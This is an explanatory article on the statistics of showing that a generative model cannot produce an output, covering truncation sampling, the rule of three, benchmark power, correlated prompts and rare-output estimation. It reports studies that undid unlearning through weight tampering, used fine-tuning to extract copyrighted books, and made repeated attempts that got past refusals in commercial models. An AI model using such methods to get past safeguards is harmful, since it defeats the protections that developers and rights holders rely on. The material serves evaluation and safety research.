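# What evidence could establish that a generative model cannot produce something

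## What it means to say a model cannot produce something

A generative model is a machine-learning system that produces new text, images, sound or code in response to an input. Examples include the large language models behind chatbots and the diffusion models behind many image generators. Developers, regulators and researchers often need to say that a model cannot do something. A company may tell a court that its model cannot reproduce a novel, a safety team may tell a regulator that a model cannot carry out a cyberattack, and a researcher may report that an image model can no longer produce images in a certain artist's style. Each of these is a negative capability claim, a claim that a model cannot produce a given kind of output under stated conditions. People tend to leave out the conditions, and without them "cannot" has several meanings, so the same claim about a model can be true in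 one sense and false in another.

### From prompt to output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. Its input, the prompt, is a sequence of tokens. The model uses the prompt to compute a probability distribution, which gives the chance that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A sampler, which is a separate and much simpler program, draws one token from the distribution and adds it to the sequence. The model then runs again on the longer sequence, so a reply of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds.

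The distribution depends on the prompt and on the weights, the billions of numbers inside the model. A training program sets the weights by running the model on stretches of existing text and repeatedly adjusting them so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. Whatever the model learns from that text, whether a fact, a style or a whole page of a novel, is stored in the same weights, and nobody can simply look up a passage in them. After training, the weights stay fixed unless someone fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data.

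The last step of the computation matters most here. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, describes it as follows. For each token v the network computes a score z_v, its logit, which can be any real number. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probability of a longer string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Diffusion models instead turn random noise into a picture step by step, but they too have a range of possible outputs for a single prompt.

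### Why zero probability is the wrong test

A language model computes each token's probability from the exponential of its logit, and an exponential is never zero. Ignoring rounding errors, every token therefore has a positive probability after every prompt, and so does every string within the length limit. Changing the temperature, which divides all the logits by a constant to make the output more or less varied, does not alter this. If "cannot" meant "has probability zero", any language model with a plain sampler could produce every string within its length limit.

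But a program that ignores its prompt and picks tokens uniformly at random also has a nonzero probability of producing any given passage. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it will write a particular 100-token passage about once in 10^470 attempts. People who say that a model can recite a novel mean more than that the probability is above zero.

Real systems often do give strings a probability of exactly zero, but this is no more informative. Many samplers set the probability of unlikely tokens to zero and rescale the rest before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to some share p, often 90 or 95%. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) gives an example. For a text that opens with the word "Donald", GPT-2 large, an early OpenAI model, puts 96% of the probability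 on "Trump". Top-p at 95% keeps only that token, so from this opening the system cannot write "Donald Duck". That is not good evidence that the model's weights hold no information about Donald Duck. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and Sabharwal, 2023) points out that any such threshold discards some tokens that occur in real text, so a better choice of cut-off would not remove the problem. The extreme case is greedy decoding, which always takes the single most probable token and so gives every string but one a probability of zero for each prompt.

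A usable claim that a model cannot produce something needs a probability threshold above zero. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on reasoning models, uses two thresholds. It counts success as statistically impossible below a tiny probability and a task as reliably solved above a higher one, with a band of tasks in between. The right threshold depends on who will use the model. If an output has a probability of one in 100,000, someone who tries ten times is very unlikely to get it, but someone who can draw a million samples and recognise the right one is almost certain to.

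### Four readings of "cannot"

Besides the threshold, a claim has to settle what people may do to the model while trying to get the output. Four readings are in use, mostly without labels:

- *Existence*: no input yields the output.
- *Search*: no input that someone could find with a stated amount of effort yields it.
- *Modification*: no change to the model within a stated budget, such as a certain amount of fine-tuning, makes it yield the output.
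- *Absence*: the information needed for the output is not in the weights.

The existence reading is nearly useless, though it sounds the most natural, because *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that in common architectures, for almost any output, some input produces it. The paper does not prove that anyone could feasibly find that input. A tester could not check every input either, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 strings of just 20 tokens, more than the number of particles in the known universe.

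Most testing therefore bears on the search reading, and a model can pass those tests but fail badly once it is modified. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose weights Meta has published. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge without retraining the model from scratch. The original model got 70% right on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of the knowledge to be removed. After the unlearning method with the best overall score, it got 26%, about what guessing would give. The strongest of five attacks through the prompt raised that to 28%, while the strongest of six attacks on the weights or internal activations raised it to 66%. Someone who had tried only prompts could reasonably have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

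Novels provide a second, harmless case. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o plot summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books and told it to write the passages out. The released model wrote prose that fitted the plot but never matched a book for more than 26 words in a row. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o and two other companies' models only on Haruki Murakami's novels and tested them on books by other writers. The fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, with single runs of more than 460 words. The fine-tuning data did not contain these books, so the text was presumably already in the weights. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories in the same format produced almost no long runs from *The Handmaid's Tale*, which suggests that practice at the task was not enough by itself.

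The percentages need careful reading because they pool 100 samples per passage and count any match of five words or more. In the tests on other authors, about three quarters of the matched words were in runs of only five to nine words. Long runs are better evidence, and GPT-4o's outputs covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 matching words.

That would be hard to explain if the text were absent from the weights. Liu and colleagues note that in 2023 OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". Whether weights that yield most of *Coraline* amount to a copy is for the courts to decide. But it would have been true to say that GPT-4o does not recite novels when given their plots, and this would not have been evidence about what the weights contain.

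The four readings do not form a neat ranking from weak to strong. The reading that allows modification needs a budget, because with unlimited modification anyone can train the text into the model, and the claim fails for every output. The possibility of training text in also creates the problem of telling recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge, which a later section covers. And a model can write a text that is absent from its weights if the prompt already contains it.

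### Producing and repeating

A model told to copy out a sentence will do so even if it was never trained on that sentence. Similarly, a model told to answer "91" to whatever comes next will give the right answer to 7 times 13 without multiplying anything. So the fact that some prompt makes a model output a text is poor evidence that the model has memorised the text. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* against an earlier definition of memorisation, under which any model could be said to have memorised anything.

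One way to account for what the prompt contributes is to find the shortest prompt that makes the model produce a text exactly, then divide the length of the text by the length of that prompt, both in tokens. If the ratio is above one, the model has supplied something that the prompt did not, and the text counts as memorised. In one example, adding two well-chosen tokens to a plain request for a famous quotation made the model produce a particular quotation of about twenty words. The measure also detected memorisation when an instruction to withhold famous quotations stopped the model from giving one on request, because a short prompt could still extract it.

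The rule has gaps. "Count from 1 to 1,000" is a short prompt with a very long output, but no one would call the output memorised. Schwarzschild and colleagues set such cases aside as a grey area. Nobody can be sure of having found the shortest prompt, so a low ratio may only reflect a poor search. Liu and colleagues instead excluded from their count any phrase already in the plot summary. For tasks other than recitation, there is no standard way to discount what the prompt supplies. How much a hint may give away remains a matter of judgement, but researchers can at least state what they allowed.

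### A template for a testable claim

Claims that a model cannot do something usually start out vague. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer might narrow "the AI system cannot uplift cyberattackers", which no experiment can settle directly, to the claim that the system scored no higher than a named human baseline on a named set of tasks. Any negative capability claim can be narrowed in the same way. The narrowed claim must state five things, which the table fills in, with illustrative numbers, for the claim that a model cannot recite a particular novel.

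| What the claim must state | Filled in for a novel |
|---|---|
| Outputs counted | Any run of 100 or more consecutive words that matches the published text, ignoring punctuation |
| Inputs allowed | Any prompt of up to 300 words that quotes no more than the novel's first sentence; quoted words do not count towards the run |
| Tools and modifications allowed | No web search and no files; output filters switched off; weights unchanged |
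| Effort | 500 prompts, some written by people and some found by automated search, with 1,000 samples of each |
| Probability threshold | For none of these prompts does a sample contain such a run with a probability above 1 in 100 |

Small changes to these entries can reverse the conclusion. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to get four commercial models to continue *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from its opening words (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They counted only long, nearly verbatim stretches. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with a plain request and produced 76.8% and 70.3% of the book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers tried repeatedly to get round the refusals. Claude produced 95.8% of the book after 258 attempts. GPT-4.1 complied after 5,179 attempts but stopped at the end of the first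 chapter, having produced 4.0% of the book.

Whether GPT-4.1 can recite the novel depends on how much text it has to produce. It can produce a long passage, but this run provides no evidence that it can produce half the book. A tester who gave up after 1,000 attempts would have reported that it could not produce even the long passage. Ahmed and colleagues say that they do not claim to have extracted as much as possible from any of the four models, and they used different settings for each, so the figures cannot be used to rank them.

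The entry about filters determines whether the claim is about the model or the product built around it. Goemans and colleagues use "inability" only for a system that cannot do something "even absent any safeguards". If a system fails only because a filter or a trained habit of refusing stops it, the claim needs a different argument, about how well the safeguard holds. The 5,179 attempts on GPT-4.1 mostly measured a safeguard.

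The effort entry is also easy to get wrong, because testers have to say what counts as one trial, as Kaur (2026) describes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred, because the attempts are not independent.

### Why success and failure weigh differently

One success shows that a model can do something, provided that the scoring was right, the prompt did not give the answer away, and the result was not a fluke. A failure leaves the question open, since another prompt might have worked. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) applies this reasoning to evidence about the mechanisms inside models. Its rule is that a negative result supports only "not established", because the pathway under test is not the only possible one.

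The likelihood ratio puts a number on the difference. It is the probability of a result if the model has the ability, divided by the probability of the same result if the model lacks it. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives the new odds. Suppose that a test brings out an ability in 20% of the models that have it, and wrongly reports one in 1% of the models that do not:

Success: 0.20 / 0.01 = 20  
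Failure: 0.80 / 0.99 ≈ 0.81

Starting from even odds, a success raises the probability that the model has the ability to about 95%, while a failure lowers it only to about 45%. Elicitation is any effort to get a model to show an ability it may have, by prompting, tools or changes to its weights. Kaur considers the case where the rival hypothesis is that the model is incapable under any elicitation. In that case, a null result (a test in which the output never appeared) for a rare output has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it provides almost no evidence that the model is incapable.

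Failure is weak evidence here because the test brings out the ability in only 20% of the models that have it. If the test brought it out in 95% of them, the ratio for a failure would be 0.05 / 0.99, or about one twentieth, which is as strong against the ability as the success above was in its favour. To measure how often a test finds the ability, evaluators need a positive control, a model known to have it. Laboratories routinely build such models, according to Kaur, but almost none report the rate.

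## What a run of failed trials shows

The simplest evidence that a model cannot produce a given output is a run of failed trials, in which a tester samples the model many times and the output never appears. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of trials, whether they were independent, and where the prompts came from.

### The rule of three

Suppose that each trial has the same probability p of yielding the output. One trial misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all miss it with probability

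P(no success in n trials) = (1 − p)^n

If the probability p of success on each trial is 1 in 1,000, then 1,000 trials all fail 37% of the time, and 3,000 trials all fail 5% of the time. A tester who has seen n failures and no successes can solve for the p at which this would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If p were any higher, n trials would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is an upper bound on p with 95% confidence. This result is known as the rule of three.

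The biostatistician James Hanley and the epidemiologist Abby Lippman-Hand introduced the rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) retell one of its examples in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. An old contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has been given to 167 patients without any reaction. The bound is 3/167, or 1.8%, so the new agent could still cause serious reactions at ten times the old agent's rate. The textbook confidence interval is useless here because its width is calculated from the observed rate and is zero when that rate is zero.

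A decade later, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) repeated the same reminder in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, for surgeons who were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. They give the rule for samples above 30, where the approximation is close.

Even a very long run of trials without the output leaves room for many occurrences if the model is widely used. Three million such trials put an upper bound of one in a million on the rate. At that rate, a billion uses would produce the output about a thousand times. Estimating much lower rates requires methods that work without observing the output, which the next section covers.

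The bound reflects how much testing has been done, and the true rate may be far below it. In drug safety, where regulators require the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, it can make an unseen side effect look more frequent than it is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Other knowledge can narrow the range. Winkler and colleagues based a prior for the contrast agent on the old agent's record, and the 95% bound fell from 1.8% to 0.11%. But priors that statisticians regard as neutral gave bounds anywhere from nearly zero to 1.8%, so when there are no successes, the bound depends heavily on the prior. An earlier model's record is an unreliable prior for a new model that is more capable.

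### Passing a benchmark by luck

Kaur applied these formulas to the public benchmarks that developers use to check for harmful outputs. One of them, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. If a model produces no harmful output on any of them, the exact 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful outputs is 0.57%, or one in 174. Recomputing the bound as 1 − 0.05^(1/520) gives the same figure.

A related quantity, the false-certification probability, is the chance that a model with a given true rate of harmful output passes the whole test without producing any. For a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 520 prompts, it is 0.999^520, or 59.4%, matching the figure Kaur reports. The table gives the probability for other rates and test sizes. The largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's review had 2,100 prompts.

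| True rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The chance that a model which has passed is a bad one depends on how common bad models were to begin with, as well as on the 59.4%. The table shows that existing benchmarks are large enough to detect outputs that turn up once in a hundred prompts, but far too small for those that turn up once in ten thousand.

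Kaur uses the likelihood ratio to measure how far a clean result should shift someone's beliefs, which depends a good deal on the rival hypothesis. Kaur compares a rate of 1 in 1,000 with half that rate, because safety reports often claim to have halved a rate. The ratio for 520 clean prompts is (0.999/0.9995)^520 = 0.77, so someone who began at even odds would lower the probability of the higher rate only to 44%. If the rival is a rate of zero, the ratio is 0.999^520 = 0.59, and the probability falls to 37%. Shifting the odds tenfold takes 4,602 clean prompts against the halved rate and 2,302 against zero. The halved rate takes twice as many because its chance of producing a clean run is closer to that of the higher rate.

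Kaur's main figures use the halved rate as the alternative hypothesis, which suits a claim that a new version is safer than the last one. A rate of zero is a closer fit for a claim that a model cannot produce something, so the figures make clean results look about half as informative as they are for that claim.

The same formula gives a rate below which no benchmark of practical size is informative. Kaur supposes that a tester can run at most 100,000 independent trials and wants the odds to shift by at least a factor of two. A run of failures can then distinguish a rate from half that rate only if the higher rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000, and can distinguish a rate from zero only if it is above about 0.7 in 100,000. A factor of two is a low standard, and a later section discusses how large a shift the stakes require. The limit of 100,000 trials is also an assumption. A program can check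 millions of samples for a passage from a novel, while experts who have to read every answer may manage a few hundred. Kaur does not assert that any particular hazardous output is rarer than these thresholds, since nobody has good measurements of those rates.

Kaur says that, at a rate of 1 in 100, a clean run on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. The arithmetic is correct, but the remark needs qualifying because both results favour the same conclusion, that the rate is half as high. We would expect about five harmful outputs at the higher rate and between two and three at the halved rate, so seeing only one also favours the halved rate, as Kaur notes elsewhere in the paper.

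The other is the point from the first section that a clean result is almost no evidence that a model is incapable under any elicitation. Kaur adds "whatever n is", which cannot be right if the capable model would show the output at some fixed rate p in this test, because (1 − p)^n then shrinks towards zero as n grows. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, ten thousand clean trials would be overwhelming evidence. The remark does hold for a capable model that never shows the output on this kind of prompt. Suppose that a share s of capable models would show it at rate p and the rest never would. The likelihood ratio for a clean run is then

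(1 − s) + s(1 − p)^n

which never falls below 1 − s. If s is 20%, as in the first section's example, an unlimited number of clean trials can only bring the ratio down to 0.8. Beyond a certain point more samples are wasted, and the tester needs a better way of eliciting the output, along with a positive control to estimate s. Both belong to the section on failed searches.

### Testing against a threshold

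Because a plain sampler gives every string some probability, the testable claim is that the model's success rate is below some threshold p0. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, set this up as a one-sided hypothesis test. The test assumes that the rate is p0 or higher, and the tester may reject that assumption only if there are surprisingly few successes for such a rate. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever says the capability is absent.

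To show with a 5% error rate that a model succeeds less than 1 time in 100, a tester needs 299 trials with no success, 473 with at most one, or 628 with at most two. Using the longer tests that allow a few successes raises the power, which here is the chance that a model truly below the threshold passes. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 passes the 299-trial test 74% of the time and the 628-trial test 97% of the time.

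A test can also have too few trials for any model to pass. Fifty clean trials leave an upper bound of 5.8%, so they cannot support a claim that the rate is below 1%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The tests were too small to support those claims, but the models may still lack the capabilities.

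Testers can need fewer trials if they don't fix the number in advance. In a sequential probability ratio test, the tester updates a likelihood ratio after every trial and stops once it is high enough or low enough. With the same threshold of 1 in 100, and 1 in 1,000 as the rate that should pass, each failure multiplies the ratio in favour of the lower rate by about 1.009, and each success divides it by ten. With error rates of 5% on both sides, the tester declares the model below the threshold when the ratio reaches 19, which takes 326 trials if there are no successes. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 needs about 390 trials on average, compared with 628 for the fixed design. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report a similar result, an average saving of up to 40% when the capability is absent.

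The saving is limited, because any rule that passes a model after fewer than 299 clean trials will pass a model at the threshold more than 5% of the time. The tester also has to choose the stopping rule beforehand, because running an ordinary test, looking at the result and continuing until it is favourable gives a much higher error rate than the test's stated one.

Developers usually test for many capabilities at once, and each added test raises the chance of at least one error. Suppose a model is exactly at the threshold for 20 capabilities, and each test independently has a 5% chance of wrongly declaring its capability absent. The chance of at least one wrong declaration is then 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each test is allowed a 0.25% chance of error, and the number of clean trials needed for a threshold of 1 in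 100 rises from 299 to 597. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a version based on the Simes correction, which is less strict and uses the ranking of the results.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Some negative claims rest on a comparison. For example, a developer may claim that people with access to a model do no better at a dangerous task than people without it. The usual statistical test assumes no difference between the groups, and a small or noisy study will tend to fail to reject that assumption.

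*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. The participants worked alone on a set of laboratory tasks for eight weeks. One group had the internet, and the other also had leading chatbots. Four of the 77 people in the chatbot group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not significant.

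But the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The chatbot group also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, which suggests some benefit short of completing the tasks. Hong and colleagues say that the low completion rates limit what the main result can show.

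An equivalence test reverses the starting assumption. The researcher first sets upper and lower limits based on the smallest difference that would matter, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, calls the smallest effect size of interest. The most common procedure then runs two one-sided tests, one against a true difference above the upper limit and one against a true difference below the lower limit. If the data reject both, the difference is too small to matter. In practice, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the limits. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, illustrate this with two comparisons of heart rate, using limits of three beats per minute either way. Neither shows a significant difference, but the large study establishes equivalence while the small one is inconclusive.

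For a safety claim only the upper limit matters, because the concern is that a chatbot makes people better at something dangerous. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends equivalence tests for studies of this kind, with a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and gives a fivefold improvement as an example of such an effect. The laboratory trial's interval ends at 2.62, so the trial supports a negative conclusion if the limit is a fivefold improvement, but not if it is a doubling. A researcher who chooses the limit after seeing the data can therefore reach either conclusion.

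Vaccaro and colleagues also warn against relying on strict corrections for multiple tests. This seems to contradict Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, but the two groups start from different assumptions. A Bonferroni correction makes a study's starting assumption harder to reject. It is therefore harder to conclude that a model makes a difference when the study assumes it makes none, and harder to rule out a capability when the study assumes it is present.

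### When a thousand trials are worth a hundred

All these formulas assume independent trials, and benchmark prompts often are not independent. Their writers tend to start from a modest number of templates and fill in the details, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. If the prompts come in groups of average size m, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, the standard correction is

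Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ  
Effective sample size = n / design effect

With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones. Putting 153 into the rule of three gives a bound of 2.0% instead of 0.57%. Kaur cautions that this step is a rough approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary from group to group. For these numbers, that model gives a bound of about 1.2%, still at least double the original 0.57%.

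Correlations between questions in real benchmarks can be far higher. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates its questions from a set of rules, with about 45 questions per rule. The correlation within a rule averaged 0.9, giving a design effect of about 40. The whole benchmark therefore gave only as much information as 127 to 133 independent questions, and accounting for the correlation raised the margin of error on a score of 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) also found dependence between prompts in widely used benchmarks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared methods in simulations with clustered questions and found that only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

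Repeated samples of the same prompt are the extreme case of correlated trials. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, ran each of 225 short scenarios 30 times at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time. Counting the runs as 6,750 independent trials would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. Repeated scoring has the same problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models judge each answer ten times and found that the ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. If the correlation between repeats is ρ, they are worth at most 1/ρ independent trials, so at a correlation of 0.5 no number of repeats is worth more than two.

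Repeats are still useful if the claim is about particular prompts. The example in the first section allowed 500 prompts with 1,000 samples each, and set a threshold of 1 in 100 for every prompt. If one of those prompts exceeded the threshold, the chance of all 1,000 of its samples being clean would be less than 1 in 20,000. A null result would therefore be strong evidence about those 500 prompts. For claims about other prompts, the effective sample size is at most 500. If the 500 were a random sample of the prompts users might write, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.6% on the share of such prompts that work.

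Published results often omit the information needed to make this distinction. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a reference refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Readers can therefore calculate a rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is the risk for a user who sends a prompt once.

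### Beyond the sampled prompts

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 strings of 20 tokens, far too many to test them all. Sampling can still be useful, because the rule of three depends on the number of trials and not on the size of the space. But the rule only bounds the share of strings that yield the output. Three million trials on strings drawn uniformly at random, without producing the output, would show that at most about one string in a million yields it, which could still be 10^94 strings.

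In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) consider programs that take a string of bits and either fail on it or do not, and hide the failures in a single randomly placed block of inputs. A fairly small program can implement such a block. For inputs of 100 bits, their theorem implies that a billion queries cannot reliably distinguish a program with no failing inputs from one with 10^20 of them, even if the tester chooses each query based on earlier answers. Some structures make testing easy. If the program must compute a parity function (whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd), any wrong parity function disagrees with the right one on exactly half the inputs, so a few random tests will expose it. Wu and colleagues expect the negative result to carry over to neural networks, but they have not proved it.

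If a model never produces an output in testing, the output could still be common in use, because users draw their prompts neither uniformly at random nor from a benchmark. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes a similar point about capability scores, which predict performance on tasks from the same set but not on whatever people bring to the model later. Let Q be the distribution of test prompts and P the distribution of prompts in use, and suppose the model produces the output on every prompt in some set A and on no others. If A is very rare under Q, the output will almost certainly not appear in the test. A could still be common under P, so the rate in use could be close to 100%.

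Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that its makers have hardly ever tested in snow and that then goes to someone who lives where it snows all winter. If snow makes up 1 in 1,000 test drives, the testers need 2,996 drives for a 95% chance of meeting it even once. Srivastava also puts a number on the resulting error. Let ε be the share of test inputs that set off the bad behaviour, δ the share in use, and m the number of tests. On a scale where the behaviour counts as a loss of 1 and anything else as 0, every way of estimating the loss in use has an expected error of at least

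(δ/4)(1 − ε)^m

for either a safe model or an unsafe one. With 1,000 tests, ε at 1 in 10,000 and δ at one half, the error is at least 11 percentage points.

To draw conclusions about P from Q, a tester has to assume something that links them. The simplest assumption is that no prompt is more than c times as likely in use as in the test. The rate in use is then at most c times the rate in the test, so with c = 10 the AdvBench bound of 0.57% becomes 5.7%. If users send prompts that the test could never have included, no finite c exists and this argument gives no bound. Wu and colleagues prove a more general version for several settings at once. One well-chosen sample can serve for all the settings if they overlap enough, but if they do not overlap, the number of tests has to grow in proportion to the number of settings.

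Kaur tried to measure the gap by comparing AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. On two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 against each other but only about 0.06 against the real queries. Harmful requests are bound to resemble each other more than they resemble ordinary conversation, however, and c cannot be calculated from average similarity. For a dangerous output, a more relevant comparison would be with the prompts of people trying to obtain it, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

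## Estimating probabilities too small to observe by sampling

If an output never appears in a series of trials, the trials give an upper bound on its probability but no estimate of it. A million trials will almost certainly not produce the output whether its true rate is one in a billion or one in a trillion. Testers who can read the model's internal numbers can often tell such rates apart, and in the simplest case they do not need to sample at all.

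### The probability of one exact string

A string's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so a tester can calculate it by running the model once on the prompt followed by the string and multiplying the probabilities of the string's tokens. If the string has 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, its probability is 0.9^50, or about one in 194. For 100 such tokens, it is about one in 38,000.

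Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, used this product to measure memorisation. The usual test had been to give the model the start of a passage, decode greedily and check whether the rest came out word for word, which gives only a yes or a no. Their measure is the number of attempts a user would need for a given chance of at least one success. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) calculates this number by solving the formula behind the rule of three for the number of trials. For the string with a probability of one in 194, a user needs 580 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it.

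Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied the measure to 200 books and 14 open-weight models. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 1 in 1,000. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Passages with a probability of at least 1% covered 91% of the book, and passages with a probability of at least 50% covered 43%. In *Sandman Slim*, a novel whose author has sued Meta, passages with a probability of at least 1% covered only 0.4% of the book. An average over many books would have hidden this difference, since the model had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled at random from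 the whole collection.

The low probabilities matter more for a negative claim. As a control, the researchers tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained. For one novel, they computed the probabilities of about 62,000 passages. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, none reached 10^-15, and with the longer prompts only one reached 10^-16. No feasible amount of sampling could have distinguished probabilities this low from one in a billion.

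Such a number is very strong evidence for a narrow claim. It applies to one prompt, and longer prompts brought out more of the books the models had seen in training, although the gains shrank as the prompts grew. It also applies to one exact wording. Cooper and colleagues used top-k sampling with k set to 40, so a single token outside the top 40 makes the whole product zero, even if each of the other 49 tokens has probability 1. Finally, it measures only the probability of output, and a model can represent an answer internally but almost never output it, as a later section discusses.

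### Near copies and paraphrases

A copy with a few words changed is still a copy for most purposes, so a tester would like to know the total probability of all the near copies, but there are too many to add up. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about 7 × 10^29 strings differ from a given 50-token passage in exactly five tokens. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) notes that, for this reason, a single run of the model can give the probability of one exact string but not this total.

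A partial solution is to add up the probabilities of only the most probable near copies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) finds these with beam search, which extends a limited number of partial continuations one token at a time and keeps only the most probable. The sum is a lower bound on the total, so it can show that a model will reproduce a passage, but showing that the model will not requires an upper bound.

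The probability of any paraphrase is even harder to estimate, and the probability of any dangerous answer is harder again. Two sets of instructions can be equally useful while sharing almost no wording, and nobody can list all the useful ones in advance. A tester has to rely on a judge, either a person or a program, to read each finished answer and decide whether it counts.

### Random inputs and a rare output

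Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the general problem. Given a model M, a distribution D of inputs and a property C that an output either has or lacks, estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D

when this probability is far below one over the number of samples the tester can afford. They studied a deliberately simple version. The inputs were strings of random tokens from eight distributions, such as random English words or random pieces of Python code. The model always chose its most probable next token, and the property was that this token was a particular rare one. The three models had one, two and four layers, while large language models have dozens.

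Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, and kept target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs, too few for most of the targets to appear even once under plain sampling.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution q, under which the output is common, and corrects for the change. Each input that yields the output is weighted by p(x)/q(x), its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. Suppose a model gives the output when, and only when, the input ends in a certain word, which happens once in a million inputs. A tester who makes half the inputs end in that word will see the output half the time, and each occurrence counts as 0.000001/0.5, or two in a million. The other samples count as zero, so the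 average is one in a million, the correct probability.

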